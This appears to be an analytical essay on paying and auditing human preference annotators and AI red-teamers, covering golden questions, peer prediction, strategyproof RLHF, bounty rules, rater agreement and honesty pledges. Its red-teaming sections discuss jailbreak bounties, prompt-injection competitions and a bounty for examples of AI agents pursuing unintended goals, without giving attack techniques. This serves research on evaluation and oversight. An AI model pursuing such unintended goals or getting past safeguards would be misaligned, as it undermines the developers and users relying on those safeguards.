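A hard commitment device makes a bonus, a deposit or future work depend on measured quality. Suppose a developer mixes ten golden questions into a batch, each with two possible answers, and pays a bonus for getting at least eight right. A worker who guesses will earn the bonus 5.5% of the time, and one who reads carefully and gets each question right 90% of the time will earn it 93% of the time. Careful reading therefore raises the chance of a bonus by 87.5 percentage points. If the worker values the time and effort of reading the batch carefully at $2, the bonus must exceed 2 / 0.875, or about $2.29, to make careful reading worthwhile.

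That assumes the worker either reads every pair or guesses on every pair, but real workers can read most pairs and guess on the rest. With a bonus of $2.29, the most profitable plan is to guess on about 6% of pairs, because reading them barely improves the chance of passing. The bonus would have to reach about $2.90 to make reading every pair the most profitable plan.

Adding more golden questions doesn't solve this on its own. With 100 questions and a pass mark of 80, the careful worker passes 99.9% of the time, but one who guesses on a tenth of the pairs still passes about 96% of the time. With a $2.29 bonus, guessing that often saves the worker 20 cents of effort and costs 8 cents in lost bonuses. The developer also has to raise the pass mark, or pay for each correct answer instead. In the ten-question batch, careful reading produces four more correct answers than guessing, so paying more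 than 50 cents per correct answer makes each additional pair worth reading carefully.

A deposit works the same way in reverse, with the worker handing over $2.29 and getting it back for passing. The developer still pays for care, because people will take the job only if the basic pay covers their effort and the 7% chance that a careful worker fails and loses the deposit. The deposit also shuts out anyone who can't spare the money.

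Access to future work is a stronger incentive because it may be worth far more than any single bonus. Losing it is also the harshest penalty for bad luck. If the developer dropped workers the first time they failed the ten-question test, about half of those who are 90% accurate would be gone after ten batches.

All of this depends on having something to compare the annotator's answers with.

| Check | Compared with | Evidence for its use in paying people |
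|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | A known answer | Theorems, and a study with 90 paid annotators |
| Expert review | An expert's choice on the same pair | Theorems, and calculations from existing datasets |
| Repeated pairs | The annotator's own earlier choice | Theorems, and calculations from existing datasets |
| Strong model against weak model | Which model is known to be better | A theorem, and simulated users |
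| Peer prediction | Other people's answers | Theorems, tests on existing data, and a few experiments with people |

### Questions with a known answer

A golden question about preferences needs an answer that almost every careful reader would choose, and it has to look like the annotator's other questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* proposes using an existing reward model to find such questions, by selecting the pairs on which the model is most certain. In most of the six datasets tested, the model's predictions for the most certain tenth of pairs matched the recorded choice more than 90% of the time. The researchers suggest that experts then check the selection, and that developers use between a few tens and a hundred questions, since annotators can learn to recognise a small set.

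One experiment recruited 90 people through Prolific. Each person saw nine pairs of answers and chose the safer one in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were golden questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the basic pay. For 45 people, the golden questions looked like all the others. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added line that identified each as an attention check and told them which response to select.

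| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, passed both | Accuracy, failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Looked like the other questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Carried an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Both kinds of question separated better annotators from worse ones, and the hidden questions seemed to do it more sharply. But with so few annotators, each judging only seven other pairs, that difference could easily be due to chance. One instructed question was also flawed because the response that earned the bonus explained how to humiliate an ex-partner on social media. An annotator who read both responses and correctly chose the safer one would fail if they overlooked the instruction.

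The study shows that golden questions can help decide who should get a bonus. It can't show whether a bonus makes people more careful, because the researchers offered it to everyone.

Another problem with letting a reward model pick the questions is that annotators then earn their bonus by agreeing with its existing judgments. If the model assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, annotators who notice the error will look careless, which is one reason to keep the expert check. A chatbot would probably do very well on these questions too, since they have the clearest answers.

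### Asking twice, or asking an expert

Most pairs have no obvious answer. To check the annotations, a developer can have an expert judge some of the pairs again or show some to the same annotator twice. Liu and colleagues describe expert review as the usual method in the industry.

Their model, in which careless answers are coin flips, predicts how often the answers will match. If η is the share of pairs the annotator treats carefully and δ/2 is how often a careful annotator contradicts an earlier choice, the chance that two answers to the same pair agree is

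½ + η(1 − δ)/2.

Suppose careful annotators contradict themselves on 5% of repeated pairs, so δ is 0.1. Someone who is careful only 80% of the time will contradict themselves on 14%. About 50 repeated pairs are enough to catch that person 80% of the time while wrongly flagging an always-careful annotator only 5% of the time.

Expert review needs far more checks when careful people disagree. If 80% of careful people prefer answer A, and the expert is as likely to prefer it as any other careful person, a fully careful annotator will agree with the expert only 68% of the time. An annotator who is careful 80% of the time will agree 64.4% of the time. Telling these two annotators apart with the same error rates takes about 1,060 checked pairs.

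Liu and colleagues did a more general calculation with four existing preference datasets, assuming the best possible test. For three of the datasets, an expert would have to inspect roughly 100 to 500 answers per annotator to keep errors reasonably low. They point out that a company that could afford this could hire the experts to annotate instead, but would then need a way to assess the experts.

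Repeating pairs looks like the better method here, but that depends on careful annotators being consistent. If all careful annotators were torn between frankness and tact, and picked the frank answer three times out of four, agreement would be 62.5% with full care and 60% with 80% care. Telling those two rates apart would take more than 2,000 repeats.

The model also leaves out a way to game payments for consistency. An annotator who learns that consistency earns money can click the longer answer every time and collect the whole bonus without reading anything. Golden questions would catch some of these annotators if the shorter answer is correct on about half of them.

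### How good can a bonus scheme get?

Both papers then analyze what the developer can achieve by basing pay on these measurements. The developer announces a pay rule, and the annotator chooses the amount of care that best balances pay against effort. Both papers compare the result with an ideal case in which the developer sees the annotator's care directly and pays for it. The developer actually sees only n checked answers, so it does somewhat worse than in the ideal case.

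Liu and colleagues proved that this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with a pass-or-fail bonus, and in proportion to 1/n with pay that rises steadily with the score, which is the fastest rate possible under any pay rule. Going from 100 checks to 400 would therefore cut the loss to about 44% of its original size with a pass-or-fail bonus and to 25% with steadily rising pay. The golden-question paper extends the pass-or-fail result to many other ways of measuring quality.

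The loss exists because the annotators in these models dislike risk. A careful annotator sometimes fails a test through bad luck, so the developer has to pay extra to make annotators accept that risk. If they cared only about their average earnings, steady pay would reach the ideal with any number of checks. The pass-or-fail bonus does badly because a more accurate test lets annotators aim just above the pass mark more safely, the same problem that appeared with 100 golden questions.

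These theorems describe rates rather than amounts, so a developer can't use them to work out whether 100 checks are enough. They also assume that annotators understand the pay rule and work out the best response to it. Liu and colleagues illustrated their results with existing datasets and invented values for effort and pay. The lesson is still useful in practice, because paying a little for each good answer is as easy as setting a pass mark.

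### Users whom nobody pays

Some preference data come from ordinary users. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. Users write their own prompts, so the developer can't insert golden questions. It also can't expect anyone to answer the same question twice.

*Users as Annotators* suggests generating the two responses with different models, one known to be better than the other. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's response with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η will prefer it with probability

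½ + η(μ − ½).

If attentive users choose the stronger model 74% of the time, random guessers 50%, and one user 62%, that user's estimated attentiveness is 0.12 / 0.24, or one half. But with only 50 choices, the margin of error is so wide that the user could be almost anywhere between guessing at random and fully attentive. Combining data from many users helps, as does a bigger difference between the models.

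The researchers tested the idea on 400 simulated users, using a reward model to simulate an attentive person. Removing the 20% of users who seemed least attentive raised the trained model's win rate against the starting model by one to six percentage points in four comparisons. Filtering did not help when both responses came from equally good models, because attentive and careless users then choose each model equally often.

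Simulated users don't have unusual tastes. A real user who likes short answers might keep choosing the weaker model because it writes less, and the filter would classify that user as careless. The method therefore needs testing on people before it is used to decide whose preferences count. It also gives users no reason to read more carefully, since it only sorts the data, although the paper mentions possibly adding credits or badges for attentive feedback.

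### Paying people according to other people's answers

Peer prediction doesn't require known answers. The simplest version pays two people when they agree. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, shows that this leads people to guess what most others will say. Someone who recognises a picture of an Iberian lynx earns more by typing just "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. An annotator with unusual taste would likewise earn more by hiding it.

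A better rule pays two annotators $1 each if they agree on the same pair, then takes $1 from each if their answer matches the other's answer to an unrelated pair. Suppose that in every pair, 80% of careful people prefer the same answer, and the platform shuffles which answer is on the left. Two careful annotators who answer honestly will agree on the same pair 68% of the time and on unrelated pairs 50% of the time, so each earns 18 cents on average. If everybody always clicks left, their answers always match on both, and they earn nothing.

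Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a payment of this kind for comparisons. It uses overlapping pairs, such as A with B and B with C, so each person has to judge only one pair. They proved that honesty earns a person the most if everyone else is honest, and that everyone being honest pays more than any other stable pattern in which everyone behaves alike.

Annotators can still cheat by all clicking the longer answer. They then agree on the same pair every time and on unrelated pairs half the time, so each earns 50 cents instead of 18. The proof covers people who have only their own judgement to go on, but real annotators can all see which answer is longer. They can settle on length without communicating because it is an obvious choice.

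The best-known scheme, which Prelec introduced in 2004 as the Bayesian truth serum, asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. For someone who picks answer k, the score is

ln(x_k / ȳ_k) + α[x_A ln(y_A / x_A) + x_B ln(y_B / x_B)].

Here x is the actual share of people who gave a particular answer, y is this person's prediction of that share, ȳ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions, and α sets how much accurate prediction counts.

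Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer A and 40 prefer B. People tend to treat their own taste as a sign of what others like, so those who prefer A predict that 60% will choose A, and those who prefer B predict that 40% will. The geometric average of the predictions is about 51% for A and 47% for B. The first part of the score is ln(0.60 / 0.51), or +0.16, for choosing A and ln(0.40 / 0.47), or −0.16, for choosing B. The second part is zero for people who predicted the shares exactly and −0.08α for the rest.

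The people who preferred B lost, but they couldn't have known they would. Each expected B to be more popular than the others predicted, so B looked like the better answer to give. In theory, this is how the scheme rewards honesty in a large group of people who reason this way and trust each other to be honest.

### Do people respond to these schemes?

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such mechanisms and called the evidence that they make people more truthful "limited and generally weak". One reason is that hardly anyone understands how these mechanisms turn answers into money, and an incentive has little effect on people who don't understand it. Few annotators would work through the formula above.

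Lehmann reviews an experiment, published by Gao and others in 2014, in which players paid through peer prediction coordinated on untruthful reports. Asking people for the truth without rewarding them for it worked better.

Simpler schemes have done well in forecasting. Karger and others recruited 1,284 people through Prolific for ten forecasting tasks. They told one group that it would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with a record of unusual accuracy. This group's forecasts were significantly more accurate than those of people without this incentive. Atanasov and others found that scoring people against a combination of other people's forecasts improved accuracy for unlikely events about as much as scoring them against actual outcomes.

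These successes probably don't carry over to preference data. Forecasters who try to match the experts are also trying to be right, since the experts are probably close to the truth, but an annotator who tries to match the experts' taste has stopped reporting their own. That is fine if the annotator's job is to apply the designers' standards, but it defeats the purpose of a study of what the public likes.

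Newer theory addresses other weaknesses. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, note that the usual proofs assume people care only about their average score, which isn't true if, for example, only scores above some threshold earn a bonus. For questions with two possible answers, they designed a rule under which honesty gives the best chance of reaching any threshold. Yu (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, proved a similar result for people who rank several items, and tested the payments on artificial data and an existing dataset of sushi preferences. A test on existing data can show what honest people would have earned, but not whether the payments would have made anyone honest.

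Lehmann's own advice is to avoid these schemes whenever the truth can be obtained, even at some expense. A developer who can't afford to check every answer can check a random 5% and pay 20 times as much for each of those that is correct. The average reward is the same, although people who dislike risk will value it less.

### Annotators who want to change the model

The discussion so far assumes that annotators care only about money and effort. Some may also care how the model turns out, and peer prediction isn't designed for them because its proofs assume that people don't care how their answers are used.

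Annotators who want to influence the model can gain by exaggerating their preferences. Suppose an annotator mildly prefers formal answers and would honestly choose them 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, formal answers then score 0.85 points higher than informal ones for this person. If the annotator chooses them 95% of the time instead, the gap appears to be 2.94 points. Suppose also that four colleagues each score formal answers half a point lower than informal ones, and the developer averages all five gaps. The exaggeration moves the average from −0.23 to +0.19, so the model becomes formal even though four of the five people prefer informal answers.

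A promise to be truthful may not prevent this, because the annotator is already saying what they think each time they say the formal answer is better. The formula also treats how *consistently* they say it as information, and few annotators would know that.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that two existing methods of learning from diverse annotators can be manipulated in this way. For one method, they constructed a case in which a single annotator ruins the result for everyone by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody, including that annotator, cares about.

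A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. The same paper shows that with k annotators, any fully strategyproof method will in the worst case deliver at most 1/k of the benefit they would have gotten from the best model, so at most a fifth for five people. The proof relies on a classic result about voting, that a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. Everyone else may hate the outcome that one voter picks, and a fixed pair of options may both be useless. This is a worst case, and real annotators will usually agree about a lot.

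To do better, the researchers make further assumptions and accept a method that is only approximately strategyproof. The method estimates each annotator's preferences separately, then takes the median across annotators for each feature. In the example about formality, the median is −0.5 whether or not the first annotator exaggerates. The most anyone can gain by misreporting shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons each annotator makes, so quadrupling the comparisons roughly halves it.

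The median ignores how strongly people feel. If three people like emojis slightly (+0.2) and two strongly dislike them (−2), the median is +0.2 and the model will use emojis, even though the average is −0.68. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods with a similar drawback. One counts only which way each person would vote on each question the model will face, and ignores how much they care. The other follows the preferences of one person chosen at random. Nobody gains by exaggerating under either method. The analysis treats people's reported preferences as already known, so it leaves out errors in estimating them.

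Two other proposals keep the strength of people's preferences, but they need a way to check or price those preferences, which preference data usually lack. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, give more weight to workers whose reports later prove accurate. This suits their example of traffic reports, which a company can check against road sensors, but there is no similar check for which of two poems is better. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, pay people according to how their reported preferences affect everybody else's costs. They proved that this makes honesty approximately the best policy and tested it in a simulated electricity market, where a household's inconvenience has a price, but an annotator's wish for a more formal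 chatbot has no obvious price.

None of these papers measures how many annotators actually try to steer a model. Hao and Duan mention weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain to gain influence, and online workers who lie on screening questions to get better-paid tasks. The workers want money, so golden questions or proof of qualifications would address their lying more directly than a new way of counting votes. Steering matters most when there are few annotators and each has a lot of influence, or when many people with the same cause sign up together.

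### What companies say they do

The golden-question paper, which has a co-author at Meta, describes the current system as relying on "an honor code" or on cumbersome checks by experts. The description doesn't specify what annotators have to sign or how often anyone checks their work.

Suppliers and their workers have given more specific accounts, including accounts of Mercor's contractual ban on using language models and the review of contractors' work on OpenAI projects. A worker on Outlier, another platform for training AI, complained online about people who tried to cheat and then "got kicked off and didn't get paid". Together, these accounts describe a contractual promise, human review, and the loss of pay and access for anyone who fails the review.

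That arrangement is already a hard commitment device, so a new pledge would be added to an audit rather than replace it. A developer therefore needs to know whether the two work together.

### Does an audit spoil a promise?

In the ten-question example, a promise could make an audit cheaper. Suppose a worker who has pledged to read everything would pay 50 cents to avoid feeling bad about guessing. Care then costs them only $1.50 more than guessing, and the bonus needed falls from $2.29 to $1.71. But people may come to see honesty as something the developer buys. If the bonus removed the worker's discomfort at breaking a promise, the bonus needed would return to $2.29.

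The experiments on promises don't show which of these happens. The auctions in Paris and Xi'an gave conflicting results on combining an oath with real profits, and so did other experiments on whether a promise still works when researchers can see who lied. But being observed isn't quite the same as being audited. Players in the tax game risked nothing by lying, whereas an annotator who fails a check can lose a bonus or a job.

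The evidence that removing checks does harm is stronger. The workers who marked cells in images were less accurate when they knew nobody would check their work. Even if audits weaken voluntary honesty a little, dropping them would make sense only if the effect were large.

A pledge probably helps most with work that an audit can't check. Golden questions, which have known answers, cover the obvious pairs, and workers who learn to recognise them can read carefully only when one appears. A specific promise to read both answers to the end also covers close pairs, where the developer has no right answer to check against. Such a promise might also cover secret chatbot use, which golden questions can miss because the chatbot can answer them correctly.

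A trial could test this with four groups of annotators: one with neither device, one with a pledge, one with a bonus for golden questions, and one with both. The researchers should compare the groups on pairs that don't count towards the bonus and that annotators can't tell apart from the rest. If the pledge improved those answers as much with the bonus as without it, developers could safely use both. If the pledge helped only when there was no bonus, a company that already audits its annotators would gain little from asking them for a pledge.

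## Can pledges improve the reports of red-teamers?

A pledge might help with the parts of a red-teamer's report that nobody can check. A developer who doubts a claimed success can often run the attack again, but that won't show how hard the red-teamer tried or whether they found a weakness and kept it to themselves. No trial seems to have tested whether a pledge makes red-teamers more honest about either.

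### What a truthful record contains

Suppose a contractor sends a model 60 separate requests, gets one harmful answer, and notices a second weakness but hasn't finished exploring it. A truthful report would accurately record all 60 requests and their results, rate the harm in the one harmful answer fairly, and mention the second weakness. It wouldn't present the one success as five findings by slightly rewording the request.

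Failed attempts matter because a model can answer the same request differently each time. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries. A red-teamer who reports only the success has said nothing false, but the developer will think the attack is far more reliable than it is.

Success rates also depend on what counts as one try. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or in about 3.4% of attempts. The paper reports an average of 12.7% because it divides successes by sessions, and a session can presumably contain several attempts.

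### What each way of paying rewards

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic programme that paid red-teamers by the piece. Most of the 324 workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations. Some repeatedly reused one sentence, changing a couple of words each time, which the researchers attribute to the incentive to finish more tasks in less time. About 50 people produced some 80% of the 38,961 attacks, so their habits could shape much of the dataset.

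Paying for each success rewards inflated claims and near-copies of a real success. Organisers can limit the copying through their rules. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, the competition with 1.8 million attempts, offered $171,800 in prizes in spring 2025. It counted only one success per person for each combination of model and target behaviour. Google merges duplicate reports to its security bounties after staff have reviewed them, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025).

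The rules of the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the mobile industry's trade body, GSMA, give participants a small reason not to submit ideas they are unsure about. Failed attempts carry no direct penalty, but the participant with the higher success rate wins a tie.

Hourly pay removes most of these temptations but gives people little reason to try hard. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which Google DeepMind paid red-teamers for their time, so that nobody had an incentive to rush. They would have earned the same for an hour of half-hearted attempts.

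*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that pays contractors a flat wage plus a bonus for more serious results, and pays members of the public only for successes. It also advises developers to make sure that contractors have no other reason to hold back effort. Contractors might hold back, for example, if they hope for another contract from a developer that would rather hear that its safeguards work.

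Bounties can also encourage people to withhold findings. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), participants look for a single prompt that gets the model to answer five biology questions it should refuse. OpenAI pays smaller awards for partial wins only at its discretion. A participant who has obtained three answers might prefer to keep working in secret, since reporting early might earn nothing and could lead OpenAI to fix the weakness.

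Gray Swan's challenge rewarded quick reporting. Ties went to whoever was faster, and the first person to succeed at every target in a weekly wave on a given model won a $300 bonus. But each wave also brought new targets and more prize money, so anyone who feared that developers would block a technique had some reason to save it for a later wave. Nobody knows how often people hold back techniques, because unreported findings leave little trace.

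### Do red-teamers and reviewers agree?

Ganguli and colleagues asked red-teamers to rate their own success from 0 to 4 after each conversation. By these ratings, about 35% of attacks succeeded. Three reviewers then rated a sample of 1,000 attacks on the same scale. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

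Agreement (kappa) among the red-teamer and three reviewers was 0.32 on the full scale. When the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, it was 0.49 among all four raters and 0.55 among the reviewers alone. Half of the pairs among four raters include the red-teamer, which implies a kappa of roughly 0.43 between a red-teamer and a reviewer. If everyone calls 35% of attacks successful, two reviewers would agree on about 80% of attacks, and a red-teamer and a reviewer on about 74%.

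Red-teamers therefore disagreed somewhat with reviewers, but reviewers also disagreed a lot with each other. Kappa doesn't show whether the red-teamers' ratings were too high or too low. No bonus depended on those ratings either, so the study can't show how much people exaggerate when they are paid for success.

In the DeepMind project, red-teamers first judged whether the model had broken a rule, and two other annotators then rated the conversation on a four-point scale. If their ratings were far apart, a third person read their reasons and gave another rating. Agreement among annotators, excluding the red-teamers' own judgements, was 0.50 on a measure similar to kappa.

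Some of the disagreement came from questions the instructions left open, such as whether a harmful stereotype in a fictional story breaks the rule. Annotators from the group under attack were also more likely to say the model had broken the hate speech rule (50% of cases, compared with 41% for other annotators). So an honest red-teamer and an honest reviewer could easily reach different verdicts.

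Agreement can be much higher. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports kappa values from 0.64 to 1.00 and attributes them to clear guidelines. Some of the judgements were also easy. Annotators agreed perfectly on refusals, but software had flagged these before people checked them.

Even careful raters can use different thresholds. *Anecdoctoring* (2025) compared two human reviewers and an AI judge in each country. Agreement was 0.96 on the American sample and 0.65 on the Indian one, where one reviewer was much stricter than the other two raters. Lowering the score needed for success from 4 to 3 raised agreement on the Indian sample to 0.985.

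Automated judges don't settle whether an attack succeeded, because they disagree with one another. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight of them to the same 1,040 answers, half from each of two models. One person's labels put the success rate at 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other, while the automated judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Some judges count any answer that doesn't refuse as a success, while others count only answers that could plausibly cause harm, so an obviously silly fake news story counts only under the looser definition.

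Only five of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. A promise to "report success honestly" would mean little without a definition, because red-teamers need to know whether success means that the model complied or that its answer could hurt someone.

### What a rerun can prove

In 2025 the research group Palisade collected examples of AI agents pursuing unintended goals. Contributors had to package each example so that the organisers could run it themselves (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025, *Misalignment Bounty*). An AI judge searched the resulting logs for real misbehaviour, and people then reviewed the examples. Nine of the 295 submissions won prizes. The other submissions weren't necessarily false, since the criteria also included novelty and the potential to go viral.

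The organisers wanted misbehaviour that arose without contrived prompts, but they acknowledge that contributors could keep refining a submission until it met the criteria. Running the finished submission shows what the agent does in that situation, but not whether the contributor found the behaviour on the first try or after changing the prompt 200 times.

Software can check some red-teaming successes directly. In the competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 39 of the 41 scenarios used software to check whether the agent had taken the forbidden action. A red-teamer's opinion of the result doesn't affect that kind of check.

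One failed rerun doesn't prove that a claim was false. An attack that works 30% of the time will fail a single rerun 70% of the time, but ten reruns have a 97% chance of at least one success. Repeated runs also show how reliable the attack is, even if the red-teamer left out failed attempts. Reruns work less well for long conversations, because the model may reply differently, so the saved messages may no longer fit. They are also of little use if the developer has since changed the model.

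| Part of the record | How an organiser can check it | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Run the attack several times | Attacks on a model that has since changed |
| Severity | Ask other reviewers to apply a written standard | Honest disagreement about the standard |
| Failures | Log every attempt on the platform | Attempts made elsewhere |
| Duplicates | Compare submissions | The same idea in very different words |
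| Effort | Log time and activity | Whether the person was really trying |
| Withheld findings | Search the logs for unreported successes | Anything found off the platform |

The last two rows are the hardest to fix. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) says that Anthropic asked red-teamers to report how long they had spent developing each attack on its newer defences. When counting queries, the researchers left out anyone whose requests the safeguards blocked 5% of the time or less, because such people might have been using the access for something else. This rule is sensible but rough, since it would also leave out a red-teamer whose attacks almost always got through and keep someone who sent hundreds of lazy attacks.

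Low effort is most dangerous when red-teamers find nothing, because the developer may take that as evidence that the model is safe. Suppose a model has a serious weakness, and each of ten contractors has a 20% chance of finding it if they try. If all ten try, the chance that everyone misses it is 11%. If only five try, the chance is 33%, but the developer receives the same ten empty reports. A pledge that persuaded one more contractor to try would lower that chance to 26%.

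A developer can test what red-teamers submit, but may never learn what they left out. With preference data, the developer always knows which response an annotator chose, but can't test whether the choice was sincere.

### Secrecy and conduct are separate promises

Red-teamers already agree to many rules. In OpenAI's biology bounty, a non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Gray Swan banned automated tools and second accounts, and told participants not to share successful attacks until 30 days after the competition.

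These agreements govern who red-teamers can share findings with and how they can work. A contractor could keep every finding from the public and still omit one from the report to the developer. The ban on automated tools comes closest to a promise of truthfulness, because anyone who submits an attack implies they wrote it by hand.

Developers can also screen red-teamers. Anthropic invited 405 people to the programme described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), most of them through a public application page. A Claude model graded applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic accepted the highest scorers. But good answers on an application don't commit anyone to reporting everything later.

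A search of arXiv, the main archive for AI preprints, found no trial of a pledge or honesty prompt with red-teamers. The search was narrow and would have missed a trial in a psychology journal or inside a company. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming projects, 38 of which used people, and identified 13 ways instructions vary. The incentives they list include payment, prizes and appeals to help make AI safer, but no honesty pledge. Many projects don't publish their full instructions, so some may have used a pledge.

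### What to ask red-teamers to promise

A useful pledge would cover what the organiser can't check. It would come just before the final report, because specific promises worked best at that point in the tax game. It could read, "I have listed every weakness I found, including any I am still working on." A promise that each claimed success is real would add less, because the organiser can rerun the attack.

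A pledge to report findings without delay probably suits red-teamers on a flat wage better than those who work for bounties. If the bounty rules make it profitable to wait, people who keep the pledge lose money to those who break it. Changing the rules would be more reliable than a pledge. For example, red-teamers could register a partial finding with a date, receive a fixed payment for it, and still be able to win the full prize later.

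Researchers could plant several weaknesses in a test model and log every message. Just before the final report, half of the red-teamers would make an honesty pledge, and the other half would read the same words as an instruction. Comparing the logs with the reports would show which weaknesses each person triggered but did not report. A second round with larger prizes would give everyone a reason to withhold findings.

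The rest of the instructions should be identical. In simulations by Feffer and colleagues, attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The attackers were AI models and the instructions also differed in other ways, so the effect on people could be quite different. Researchers would also need to ask people afterwards which weaknesses they had noticed, because people can't report a weakness they triggered without realising it.
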